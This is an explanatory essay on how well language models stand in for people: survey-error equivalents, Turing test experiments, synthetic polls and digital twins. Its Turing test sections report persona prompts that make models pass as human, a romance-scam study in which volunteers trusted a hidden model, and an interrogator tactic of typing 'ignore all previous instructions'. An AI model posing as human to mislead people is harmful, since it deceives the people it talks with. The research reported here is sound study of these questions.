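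For surveys, a model's error can be converted into a number of people. If a share p of the population would say yes and a pollster asks n people at random, the typical sampling error e is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Solving for n gives

n = p(1 − p)/e²

Suppose a model's root-mean-square error is 5 percentage points on questions that divide people evenly. The model is then about as accurate as a poll of 100 people, because 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 100. With an error of 2 points it would be as accurate as a poll of 625 people, and with 10 points, a poll of only 25. If 5 points is the average size of the error instead, the equivalent poll has about 64 people. On a question to which only 10 per cent of people say yes, a root-mean-square error of 5 points is equivalent to a poll of just 36.

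A company that wants to know whether most customers dislike its new packaging may need to ask no more than 100 people. A pollster in a close election needs far more, and can't replace them with more simulated answers from a model. Suppose the true share is 50 per cent and the model's answers average 55. With 100 simulated respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 45 to 65, which contains the true share. With 10,000, the interval narrows to roughly 54 to 56 and misses it, because the extra respondents reduce random noise but not the model's 5-point error.

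In practice, nobody knows the model's error on a new question. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate it from similar questions that people have already answered. They have the model answer each question many times, calculate a confidence interval from its first k answers, and find the largest k at which the intervals still contain the human average on nearly all the questions. After correcting for the extra width they build into the intervals, they use k to estimate how many people the model is worth. They compare the model to a call centre with that many people inside, where calling more often only reaches the same people again.

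On 385 questions from American opinion surveys, GPT-4o's answers were about as informative as a poll of 58 people, the best result among the eight models. A poll of that size has a typical error of 6.6 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. GPT-5 mini, the newest model in the comparison, ranked below GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the models predicted how many pupils would answer school mathematics questions correctly, each was only as informative as a sample of around 20 people or fewer.

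These figures leave out the few questions on which a model does worst. Huang and colleagues exclude them deliberately, and they call their measure more optimistic than one based on the largest error over all questions. Their measure suits a researcher who runs many surveys and can accept an occasional bad result, but not someone whose single important question may be one of the exceptions.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates how many real observations a conventional statistical model would need to make predictions about individuals as well as a language model given none. In data from a long-running survey of American households, the statistical model needed about 20 observations for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership. The same language model can therefore replace about 30 times as many observations on one question as on another about the same households.

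### Correcting a model with a small human sample

If a researcher can afford some interviews, the model doesn't have to be accurate by itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to measure the model's average error on a small human sample and subtract it:

estimate = average prediction for everyone − average of (prediction − real answer) for the people interviewed

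Suppose a model uses the age, income and education of 100,000 people to predict that 55 per cent of them support a policy. A researcher interviews 400 people from the same population. The model predicts 56 per cent support among them, but 49 per cent say yes. The model is 7 points too high for this group, so the researcher subtracts 7 points from the original 55 per cent to get a corrected estimate of 48 per cent.

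The correction removes the bias, but it has a sampling error of its own because it comes from only 400 people. How much the model helps depends on R², the share of the variation in people's answers that its predictions account for. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the approximate number of interviews that the combined estimate is worth:

effective n = n/(1 − R²)

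With an R² of 0.10, 1,000 interviews become as informative as about 1,110. By this measure, a model that overestimates everyone's support by 20 points can still be useful, because the correction removes the 20 points. A model that gives everyone the same 48 per cent chance of support wouldn't reduce the number of interviews needed, even if it had no bias.

So far the savings are small. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys about opinions and health. When estimating averages, conventional statistical models trained on earlier survey answers added the equivalent of 7 to 12 per cent more respondents. The best language models added less than 3 per cent, or fewer than 30 people in a survey of 1,000. Language models may do better on new questions, for which no earlier answers exist. GPT-5 mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a conventional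 model trained on 1,000 answers.

Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than the interviews alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by using the data to decide how much weight to give the predictions, which can be none. The method still assumes that the people interviewed represent the population. If supporters of the policy are more likely to refuse an interview, the correction will be wrong too.

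### Weak points of the test

An engineer using any of these methods can approve a model that fails badly in rare cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators at rating images of skin lesions. But when Calderon and colleagues looked at each feature separately, the models did well on colour and struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, both warning signs of melanoma. Wei and Zhu also warn that good overall accuracy can hide weak predictions for a small group.

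Small test sets make this worse. If a model makes no errors on 100 prescriptions, its true error rate could still be 3 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 prescriptions without an error. It would need far fewer if it tested where it expects trouble, as the FDA does with its fatty breakfast. If only one prescription in 100 uses micrograms, and the hospital is sure that the error can't occur in the others, 300 correct prescriptions in micrograms would be enough. But this works only for failures that somebody has thought of.

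Whoever sets the tolerance may also profit from a loose one. In the annotator test, ε stands for the money and effort that a model saves. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the model would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model therefore gets the most leeway where people are most expensive, which is often where mistakes do the most harm. A company selling a language model can usually choose its own limits and hide its failed studies, which a generic drug company can't do. A tolerance is more credible if the people who would suffer from the errors agree to it before anyone tests the model.

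Finally, the use may drift from what the hospital tested. The vendor may update the model, or a children's ward may start using a system that the hospital tested on adults. Software that searches for the model's highest-scoring answers may find exactly the answers that the tests missed. Even if the model and the prescriptions stay the same, a pharmacist who has seen 1,000 correct prescriptions in a row may start to check less carefully. If she goes from missing one wrong unit in 20 to missing one in four, the model's influence has grown, and the break-even limit tightens from one error in 2,500 prescriptions to one in 12,500.

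## Can people tell the difference in conversation?

The British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), proposed testing whether a questioner can tell a machine from a person in conversation. Under this test, a difference that no questioner can find may be set aside. As of late 2026, people without special training usually can't identify a well-instructed model in a text conversation of 5 to 15 minutes. There is much less evidence about longer contact, or about conversations with suspicious friends or high stakes.

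### The imitation game

Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but quickly replaced it. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. He proposed a game for three players instead. A man and a woman type answers to questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

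This is an engineer's test in the sense of the previous section. Anything the interrogator can ask in writing belongs to the set of tests. Looks and voices don't, because Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin. The man's success rate sets the tolerance. Turing also considered the objection that a machine might think in a very different way from a person. He called it a strong objection, but said it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. (Whether identical behaviour shows identical thinking is a separate question.)

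Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that this was only a prediction, but people have often mistaken it for the pass mark. In 2014, the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after fooling 33 per cent of the judges. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed.

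### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, started with a simpler version of the Turing test, in which each interrogator talked to one partner for five minutes. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time. They judged real people to be human only 67 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22 per cent.

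The three-player game should be harder for a machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2026) report an experiment of this kind in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one she thought was human. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed wouldn't give it away. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

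GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied useful facts, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The comparisons were ELIZA and GPT-4o, which had only the basic prompt. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

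| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

If interrogators had been guessing, every figure would be close to 50 per cent. ELIZA's low score shows that they could recognise a weak machine, so inattention doesn't explain the results for the two persona-prompted models. Turing's forecast makes a poor pass mark, because even ELIZA fooled the Prolific group in 27 per cent of games, three points short of the 30 per cent he predicted.

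### The persona prompt

The basic prompt gave the model a goal but no instructions on how to behave. Post-training has made these models into assistants, which tend to be thorough and polite, while students chatting for course credit are often neither. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how.

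Newer models may not share this weakness. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, told GPT-5.2 about their planned Turing test in Finnish and asked it to write the prompt. Its draft described a Finnish student or working adult under 36 who writes incomplete sentences, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. The draft also included a warning against lists and "continual friendly validation". The researchers added only an instruction about answer length, and interrogators then couldn't reliably identify the model.

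A sceptic might call the persona a trick, since a shy teenager can give short, ignorant answers without arousing suspicion. Temtsin and colleagues make a similar complaint about the prompts in the earlier two-player experiments, which they compare to Goostman's Ukrainian boy. Jones and Bergen reply that in the three-player game the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with, and that superficial tricks alone can't achieve this. Their reply addresses the worry about lenient judges, but a quiet witness may still win partly by giving the interrogator little to work with.

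### Above 50 per cent

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, which is evidence of a difference between the model and the people. Something in the conversations separated the two, and interrogators took it as a sign of humanity. Anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have identified the machine 73 per cent of the time. If the standard is that the model be indistinguishable from a person, 50 per cent would have been a closer match, because reversing the verdicts would then have been no better than guessing.

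Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. GPT-4.5 matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than most of the actual people did. People vary in how human they seem, and the human witnesses might have scored as well as the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

The participants got no feedback after each round on whether they had guessed correctly. With it, they might have learned to distrust the witness with the most convincing slang, and the model's score could have dropped quickly. Whether a model passes therefore depends on what interrogators believe about machines at the time.

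### Longer games and better-informed judges

To check whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with new Prolific participants, each lasting 15 minutes. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona prompt as the human 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa-3.1 with the same prompt 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so comparing its earlier 76 per cent with GPT-5's 59 doesn't isolate the effect of time. LLaMa-3.1 gives a fairer comparison, and its score among Prolific participants fell from 65 per cent to 56, a drop that could be due to chance.

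Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and got the opposite result. Their interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. They also ran Turing's original game, in which interrogators told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37 games. By Turing's criterion, a machine would therefore have to fool these interrogators about 57 per cent of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo managed 3 per cent. But the model was already old at the time, and its prompt told it to use formal language even though it was imitating a student. The length of a game didn't predict whether the interrogator was right, so the model and its prompt probably explain more of the result than the extra time does.

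Segersven and Henttonen expected people to be able to identify GPT-5.2 in Finnish, because models are trained on relatively little Finnish and everyday speech differs considerably from the written language. Their games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but participants asked only about five questions each while also answering someone else's. Of the interrogators, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. GPT-5.2 passed by the usual rule, but the result is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. Leaving out the undecided, the data are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35 to 68 per cent.

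Specialists can ask harder questions, and so can people who know the person being imitated. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't produce convincing talk about fear or the discipline of training. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and had 20 friends and colleagues chat with both the system and the researcher for up to ten minutes. Participants picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that could be due to chance. Each conversation had a set topic, to discourage questions that would give the answer away, such as what someone gave a friend for her last birthday.

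*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, describes the longest of these experiments. For a week, 22 volunteers texted every day with two partners, without knowing that one was a language model. They had only brief doubts about the model and trusted it more than the human partner. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. The messages apparently contained enough evidence to identify the model, but nobody had given the volunteers a reason to look for it earlier.

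### What people notice

Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half of them. Only 12 per cent included the kind of knowledge and reasoning questions Turing had imagined. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, perhaps because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either, so it's unclear whether these tactics worked or good interrogators happened to use them. Ignorance was also a useful clue, because a witness who didn't know something any AI would know was often human.

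Interrogators relied on colloquial language as a clue in 23 judgements and were right in only 2. One Finnish interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves. One witness recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry so much about what people think, in colloquial Finnish with a comma missing. The interrogator took the slang and the missing comma as signs of a person, but GPT-5.2 had written that answer.

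Children made the same kind of mistake. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a game in which middle-school pupils tried to spot AI players standing in for their classmates. Some voted out real classmates for spelling and punctuating correctly. The pupils did better when they noticed that the AI repeated itself or kept bringing up the hobbies they had told it about. One pupil pointed out that the AI never accused anyone else.

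A conversation can contain useful clues that nobody uses. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a statistical model could separate AI from human partners fairly well using features such as their tone, but people's judgements barely followed those features. This helps explain why longer conversations help so little. The ideal test would need only a few short replies to expose a base model like Chinchilla, but an interrogator who relies on slang as a clue only gets more slang from a longer chat. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to tell simulated group discussions from real ones, also found no significant overall effect of length.

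### How far the result reaches

A researcher who needs a plausible stranger for a five-minute text chat in a psychology experiment could now use a suitably prompted model. The evidence covers that use fairly well, since it comes from ordinary people who had little to lose when they chatted with strangers. It doesn't cover someone deciding whether to marry an online correspondent or lend him money. She has months to notice contradictions, and she can ask friends for advice and insist on meeting him.

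A judge could use software, but detectors that catch 97 per cent of AI-written documents have far less text to work with in a short chat. A chatbot is not necessarily a good substitute for a detector. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

People can still identify many AI systems by their speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real speakers to be human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese, but judged no artificial system to be human more than 38 per cent of the time in either language. On video calls, participants in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) mentioned delays, the voice and unnatural mouth movements, though some never realised that they were talking to an AI. These flaws may not last. According to 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗*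 (2026), 26 of 54 people (48 per cent) took a new model from the company Tavus for a real person, compared with 2.4 per cent for its previous system, though the video call lasted only one minute.

For many uses, a model doesn't need to pass as human. People who open ChatGPT or Claude for help with a tax form know that they are talking to a machine, and habits that help a model pass, such as forgetting details and dodging questions, would make it worse at the job. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply, 105,621, is convincingly human because it takes about 30 seconds and is 100 too low.

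## Can a model answer surveys and experiments in people's place?

To replace survey respondents, a model has to give believable answers and also match the share of people who hold each opinion. As of late 2026, models can match real polls on a few questions that pollsters ask constantly, and they can often predict which treatment in an experiment will have the larger effect. On most other survey questions, their errors are several times larger than a good poll's. Models that imitate particular people predict some kinds of answers well and others hardly at all.

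### Building a synthetic sample

A synthetic sample is a set of survey answers that a model produces by playing many respondents. The researcher starts with facts about real people, usually from a census or an earlier survey, and turns them into a short persona for each person. An invented example is "I am a 52-year-old woman from Ohio. I finished high school, earn about $45,000 a year and usually vote Republican." A program gives the model this persona, a survey question and the answer options, and records which option the model picks. After repeating this for a thousand or more personas, the researcher weights the answers as a pollster would, so that graduates, for example, count in proportion to their share of the population.

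Argyle and colleagues made the method well known in 2023. They wrote personas for thousands of respondents to a long-running American election survey and had a model predict how each had voted between 2012 and 2020. The predictions matched the real votes 90 per cent of the time, according to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a report by the American polling firm Verasight. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most Americans vote for the party they identify with, so predicting votes from party alone would also get most of them right. The model's training data may also have included information about past elections.

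A 2024 follow-up by Bisbee and colleagues found that synthetic answers varied far less than real ones, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months. Anyone using a model to track public opinion over time could therefore mistake changes in the model for changes in opinion.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight has published some of the most detailed tests of synthetic samples. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it also tried to build the best synthetic poll it could. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe this system, THESEUS, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records. They then used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real interviews to give each person a likely party, ideology, past vote, view of the economy and set of news habits. GPT-5.4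 estimated the probability that each simulated person would give each possible answer to 16 questions.

THESEUS was off by an average of 2.1 percentage points per answer on approval of President Trump, and by 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. A second real poll of 1,000 people would be off by about as much. But the error was 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, 11.0 on a question about the federal budget, and 12.8 on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. The average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points.

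When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

THESEUS predicted presidential approval more accurately because it had estimates of each person's party, ideology and past vote, which account for more than 95 per cent of the variation in approval. Those traits are much less useful for predicting whether someone followed the news from Venezuela. Pollsters have also published thousands of results on presidential approval for a model to learn from. Synthetic polls are most accurate on the questions for which real polls are easiest to find, which limits the practical value of the accurate results.

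Errors are larger outside politics. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, took questions that researchers had submitted and compared the answers of 2,000 real respondents with those GPT-5.2 gave when playing the same people. Over 52 questions that allowed only one answer, the average error was 14.5 points, with 12.1 on politics and 23.4 on health care. One of the largest errors was on a question about personal experience of inadequate medical care, which is very hard to predict from a person's age, income and party.

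The model did so badly on questions that allowed several answers that Morris and Leff left them out of the average. One of these asked which animals people thought they could defeat unarmed, from a house cat to a velociraptor. Across all such questions, the model never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 per cent of real respondents had picked.

A fairer test uses events that haven't happened yet. Verasight used a version of GPT-6 and 1,000 personas per state to forecast 14 Senate races, and froze the forecasts five weeks before the 2026 midterm elections. Their root-mean-square error on the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls from the same day. The forecasts were right about the winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polling averages were right in 10.

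Verasight correctly concludes that synthetic samples did not match real polls, but the gap is modest. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is about 4.2 points in each party's share. By the formula for converting errors into respondents, that is as accurate as a perfectly random poll of about 145 people. The averages of real polls did only as well as a perfectly random poll of about 245, because real polls have errors of their own and voters can change their minds in five weeks. Some of the difference could also be luck, since there were only 14 races and they all depended on the same national mood. A synthetic sample is best compared with the imperfect polls that its user could actually get.

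The Pew Research Center, a non-profit that runs many of the best-known American opinion surveys, found in September 2026 that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

Errors for groups can be large even when the national figure looks right. THESEUS was off by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for everyone together. It made Democrats less left-leaning than they are and Republicans less right-leaning, so the two errors partly cancelled out in the total. That doesn't help a party that wants to know what its own voters think.

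### Loss of variety

Models often underestimate how much people disagree. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 points. Players receive what they ask for, plus 20 more if they ask for exactly one less than their opponent. People's requests varied widely, with a median of 17, but language models almost always asked for 19 or 20.

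*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic survey respondents also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A model can produce this result even if it has learned the correct proportions. Suppose 60 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans support a policy. If the model gives the most likely answer for each persona, all of the simulated Democrats will support the policy and none of the simulated Republicans will, so a 30-point gap becomes a 100-point gap.

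Verasight's first experiment took a single answer from each persona and exaggerated both sides of a question about housing. One remedy is to ask the model for probabilities, as Verasight did with THESEUS. But a model that gives cautious probabilities can put everyone too close to the middle, and THESEUS pulled Democrats and Republicans towards an even split. This may be why Pew found exaggerated differences between groups while Verasight's newer systems understated differences between parties.

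Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, measured the problem on a larger scale. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model has to predict what share of a group chose each option. Its score is

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q)/TV(P, U))

P is the distribution of human answers, Q is the model's prediction, and U gives every option an equal share. TV is again the total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than equal shares scores 0.

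Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8, the highest of 45 models. If people split 80–20 on a yes-or-no question, a 50–50 guess is off by 30 points, and a prediction that scores 40.8 is off by about 18. It might predict 62–38, for example, which gets the majority answer right but puts its share much too low.

However, small errors lower the score sharply when people are almost evenly split. If people split 52–48 and a model predicts 57–43, the error is only 5 points, which many users could accept. But a 50–50 guess would be off by only 2, so the model scores −150. A low average therefore doesn't show that a model is useless for every purpose. The models tested were from early 2025 or before, and scores rose steadily with model size, so newer models may do better.

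In SimBench, Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76–24 on a yes-or-no question. On the most divided questions, the post-trained models did worse than the base models.

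Hu and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. Pre-training heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something that people do write, so a base model learns to cover the whole range. Post-training rewards answers that raters prefer, and a model can earn that reward by concentrating on one good answer. The comparison is imperfect because they read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the post-trained models to state percentages. The result still fits the training methods well. A synthetic sample needs to reproduce the views of the 30 per cent who disagree, even though a good assistant doesn't.

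Describing a narrower group often made predictions worse. When Hu and colleagues asked models to predict how people with a particular level of religious practice would answer, scores averaged 9.9 points lower than for the general population on the same questions. For groups defined by gender, the drop was 1.2 points. The researchers had chosen questions on which groups differed most, so the usual drop is probably smaller.

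### Predicting the results of experiments

Models do better at forecasting the effects of experiments. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show people one of several messages and measure how much each changes their answers. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 forecast the average effects in 70 American experiments of this kind. Anthis and colleagues report that the forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the real effects, after an adjustment for measurement noise. The correlation was 0.84 for ordinary people's forecasts and 0.82 for GPT-3.5's. Experts forecast the results of only some of the experiments, and did about as well as GPT-4.

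A correlation of 0.91 means the forecasts account for about 83 per cent of the variation in the effects (0.91 squared), which is very good for social science. But ordinary people's forecasts reached a correlation of 0.84, so many of these results were easy to guess. Anthis and colleagues point out that Hewitt's team didn't report how well GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict, the ones a scientist would most like to know in advance.

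Forecasts can also rank effects well and still exaggerate them, as GPT-4's doubled estimates did. Park, Zou and colleagues found much larger exaggerations when they ran five published experiments on both people and simulations of them (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024). With demographic personas, the simulated effects were typically 8.2 times as large as the real ones. With detailed information about each person, they were still 4.9 times as large, although their correlation with the real effects was 0.92.

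Simulated effects are inflated partly because simulated people's answers vary less than real people's. Researchers usually express an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the spread of individual answers. If simulated answers vary half as much as real ones, the same difference looks twice as large.

One of the five experiments had almost no effect on real people. Simulations using demographic personas showed a clear positive effect, and those using personas built from survey answers showed a clear negative one. Simulations using interviews showed no clear effect, as they should have, but one experiment is not enough to show that interviews solve the problem.

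A model may also recognise a famous experiment. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option already selected. Simulated people showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one. Success on published experiments may therefore overstate how well a model would predict new ones.

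Anthis and colleagues think researchers can already use simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting idea is worse than following up a false one. They also want researchers to register simulated predictions before collecting human data, so that failed predictions can't go unreported. They suggest asking the model to forecast as an expert instead of playing each participant, which avoids some of the assistant's tendencies, such as being unusually agreeable. Hewitt's team used a prompt like this.

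The case for exploratory use is strong, because people check the results before anyone relies on them. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it on simulated participants. Twelve social scientists tried it on studies they knew. They thought it would help them understand published procedures and try out new ones before recruiting anyone, but they stressed that the simulated results couldn't replace human evidence. A simulated participant can expose a question that nobody can answer or an instruction that contradicts the next page, even if its answers don't match people's.

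### Copies of individuals

A digital twin is a model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. If twins worked well enough, they would also solve the problem with groups, since a thousand accurate twins would make an accurate sample.

Park and colleagues published the first results of the best-known attempt in 2024. Their simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the same people matched their own answers two weeks later, a figure that is widely quoted. Simile, a start-up based on this work, has since raised $100 million, so this side of the debate has commercial interests too.

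Park and colleagues have since revised the study and run it on Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. Given one person's interview transcript at a time, the model predicted that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

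Twins given only the interviews got 69.4 per cent of the answers right. Adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised this to 72.8 per cent. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the better twins were 92 per cent as accurate as the people themselves.

A baseline for the 92 per cent figure is to give everyone the most common answer to each question. This would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent of people's own consistency. Twins given only demographic facts scored barely better, at 60.4 per cent. The best twins covered about two-thirds of the range between 59.3 per cent and people's own consistency of 79.5 per cent, which is a substantial achievement, but a smaller one than the 92 per cent figure suggests.

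The twins were much worse at predicting what people did with money in economic games, such as how much of a sum they shared with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions missed by an average of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, so giving the model two hours of each person's life story didn't make it more accurate than that simple guess. When people made the same choices again, their answers differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21.

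Peng and colleagues, mostly at Columbia University, ran a broader test and got worse results. They recruited participants for 19 new studies from an existing group of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as sharing news articles, applying for jobs and trusting hiring algorithms. GPT-4.1 received all of a person's earlier answers and predicted the new ones.

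They measured accuracy as 100 per cent minus the average error, expressed as a percentage of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 for someone who answered 5 is an error of one step out of six, which gives an accuracy of 83 per cent. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy (%) | Average correlation |
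|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 74.8 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 74.6 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 62.9 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.2 points over demographic facts, a difference that could be due to chance. They did raise the correlation, but only to about 0.2, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Squaring it shows that the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences between people. (The model that knew nothing about anyone still got a small correlation, because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

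The twins' average answers weren't very accurate either. Peng and colleagues estimated that they were about as accurate as the average of ten real people chosen at random. The researchers also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a model fitted to laboratory choices, but none did better overall than GPT-4.1. The best correlation they found with any setting was 0.23.

### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

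The same twins can have an accuracy of 75 per cent and a correlation of 0.2, because accuracy measures how close each predicted answer is to the real one, while correlation measures whether people with higher real answers also get higher predicted ones. In this invented example, six customers rate how likely they are to buy a new product on a scale from 1 to 7, and two models make twins of them.

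| Customer | Real answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Carl | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Dina | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Ed | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Fay | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Gus | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Accuracy | | 86% | 86% |
| Correlation | | 0 | 0.93 |

Each model's errors add up to five steps, so the two are equally accurate. Model A puts everyone near the middle, where most real answers are, so it would give a shop a good estimate of average interest, but its answers don't show which customers are more interested than others. Model B overestimates nearly everyone by one step, so its average is much too high, but it would correctly identify Ed, Fay and Gus as the three most likely buyers. Giving all six customers a 4 would also be 86 per cent accurate, and random answers would be about 69 per cent accurate.

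Customers therefore learn very little from a company's claim that its twins are "86 per cent accurate". They also need to know how accurate it would be to guess the most common answer for everyone, and whether the twins predict how one person's answers differ from another's.

The choice of measure explains only part of the difference between the two studies. When Park and colleagues estimated correlations across people, they got 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers, far above 0.2. Their method assumes a continuous opinion behind each answer, which usually gives higher figures than the ordinary calculation. Their questions were mostly about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, where one answer often reveals another. The interviews directly answered about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues instead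 asked people to react to new materials in unfamiliar situations. Park's twins knew a great deal about people's opinions but failed to predict their choices in economic games, which suggests that what a twin is asked to predict matters at least as much as the choice of model.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways their twins misrepresented people. The most basic is that the twins were too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Their answers were also stereotyped. Although each twin was based on a person's answers to 500 questions, its answers were closer still to those of a model given only demographic facts, such as the person's sex, age and party.

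Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A company that used twins to plan a service for poor families would get less accurate data on those families than on richer ones.

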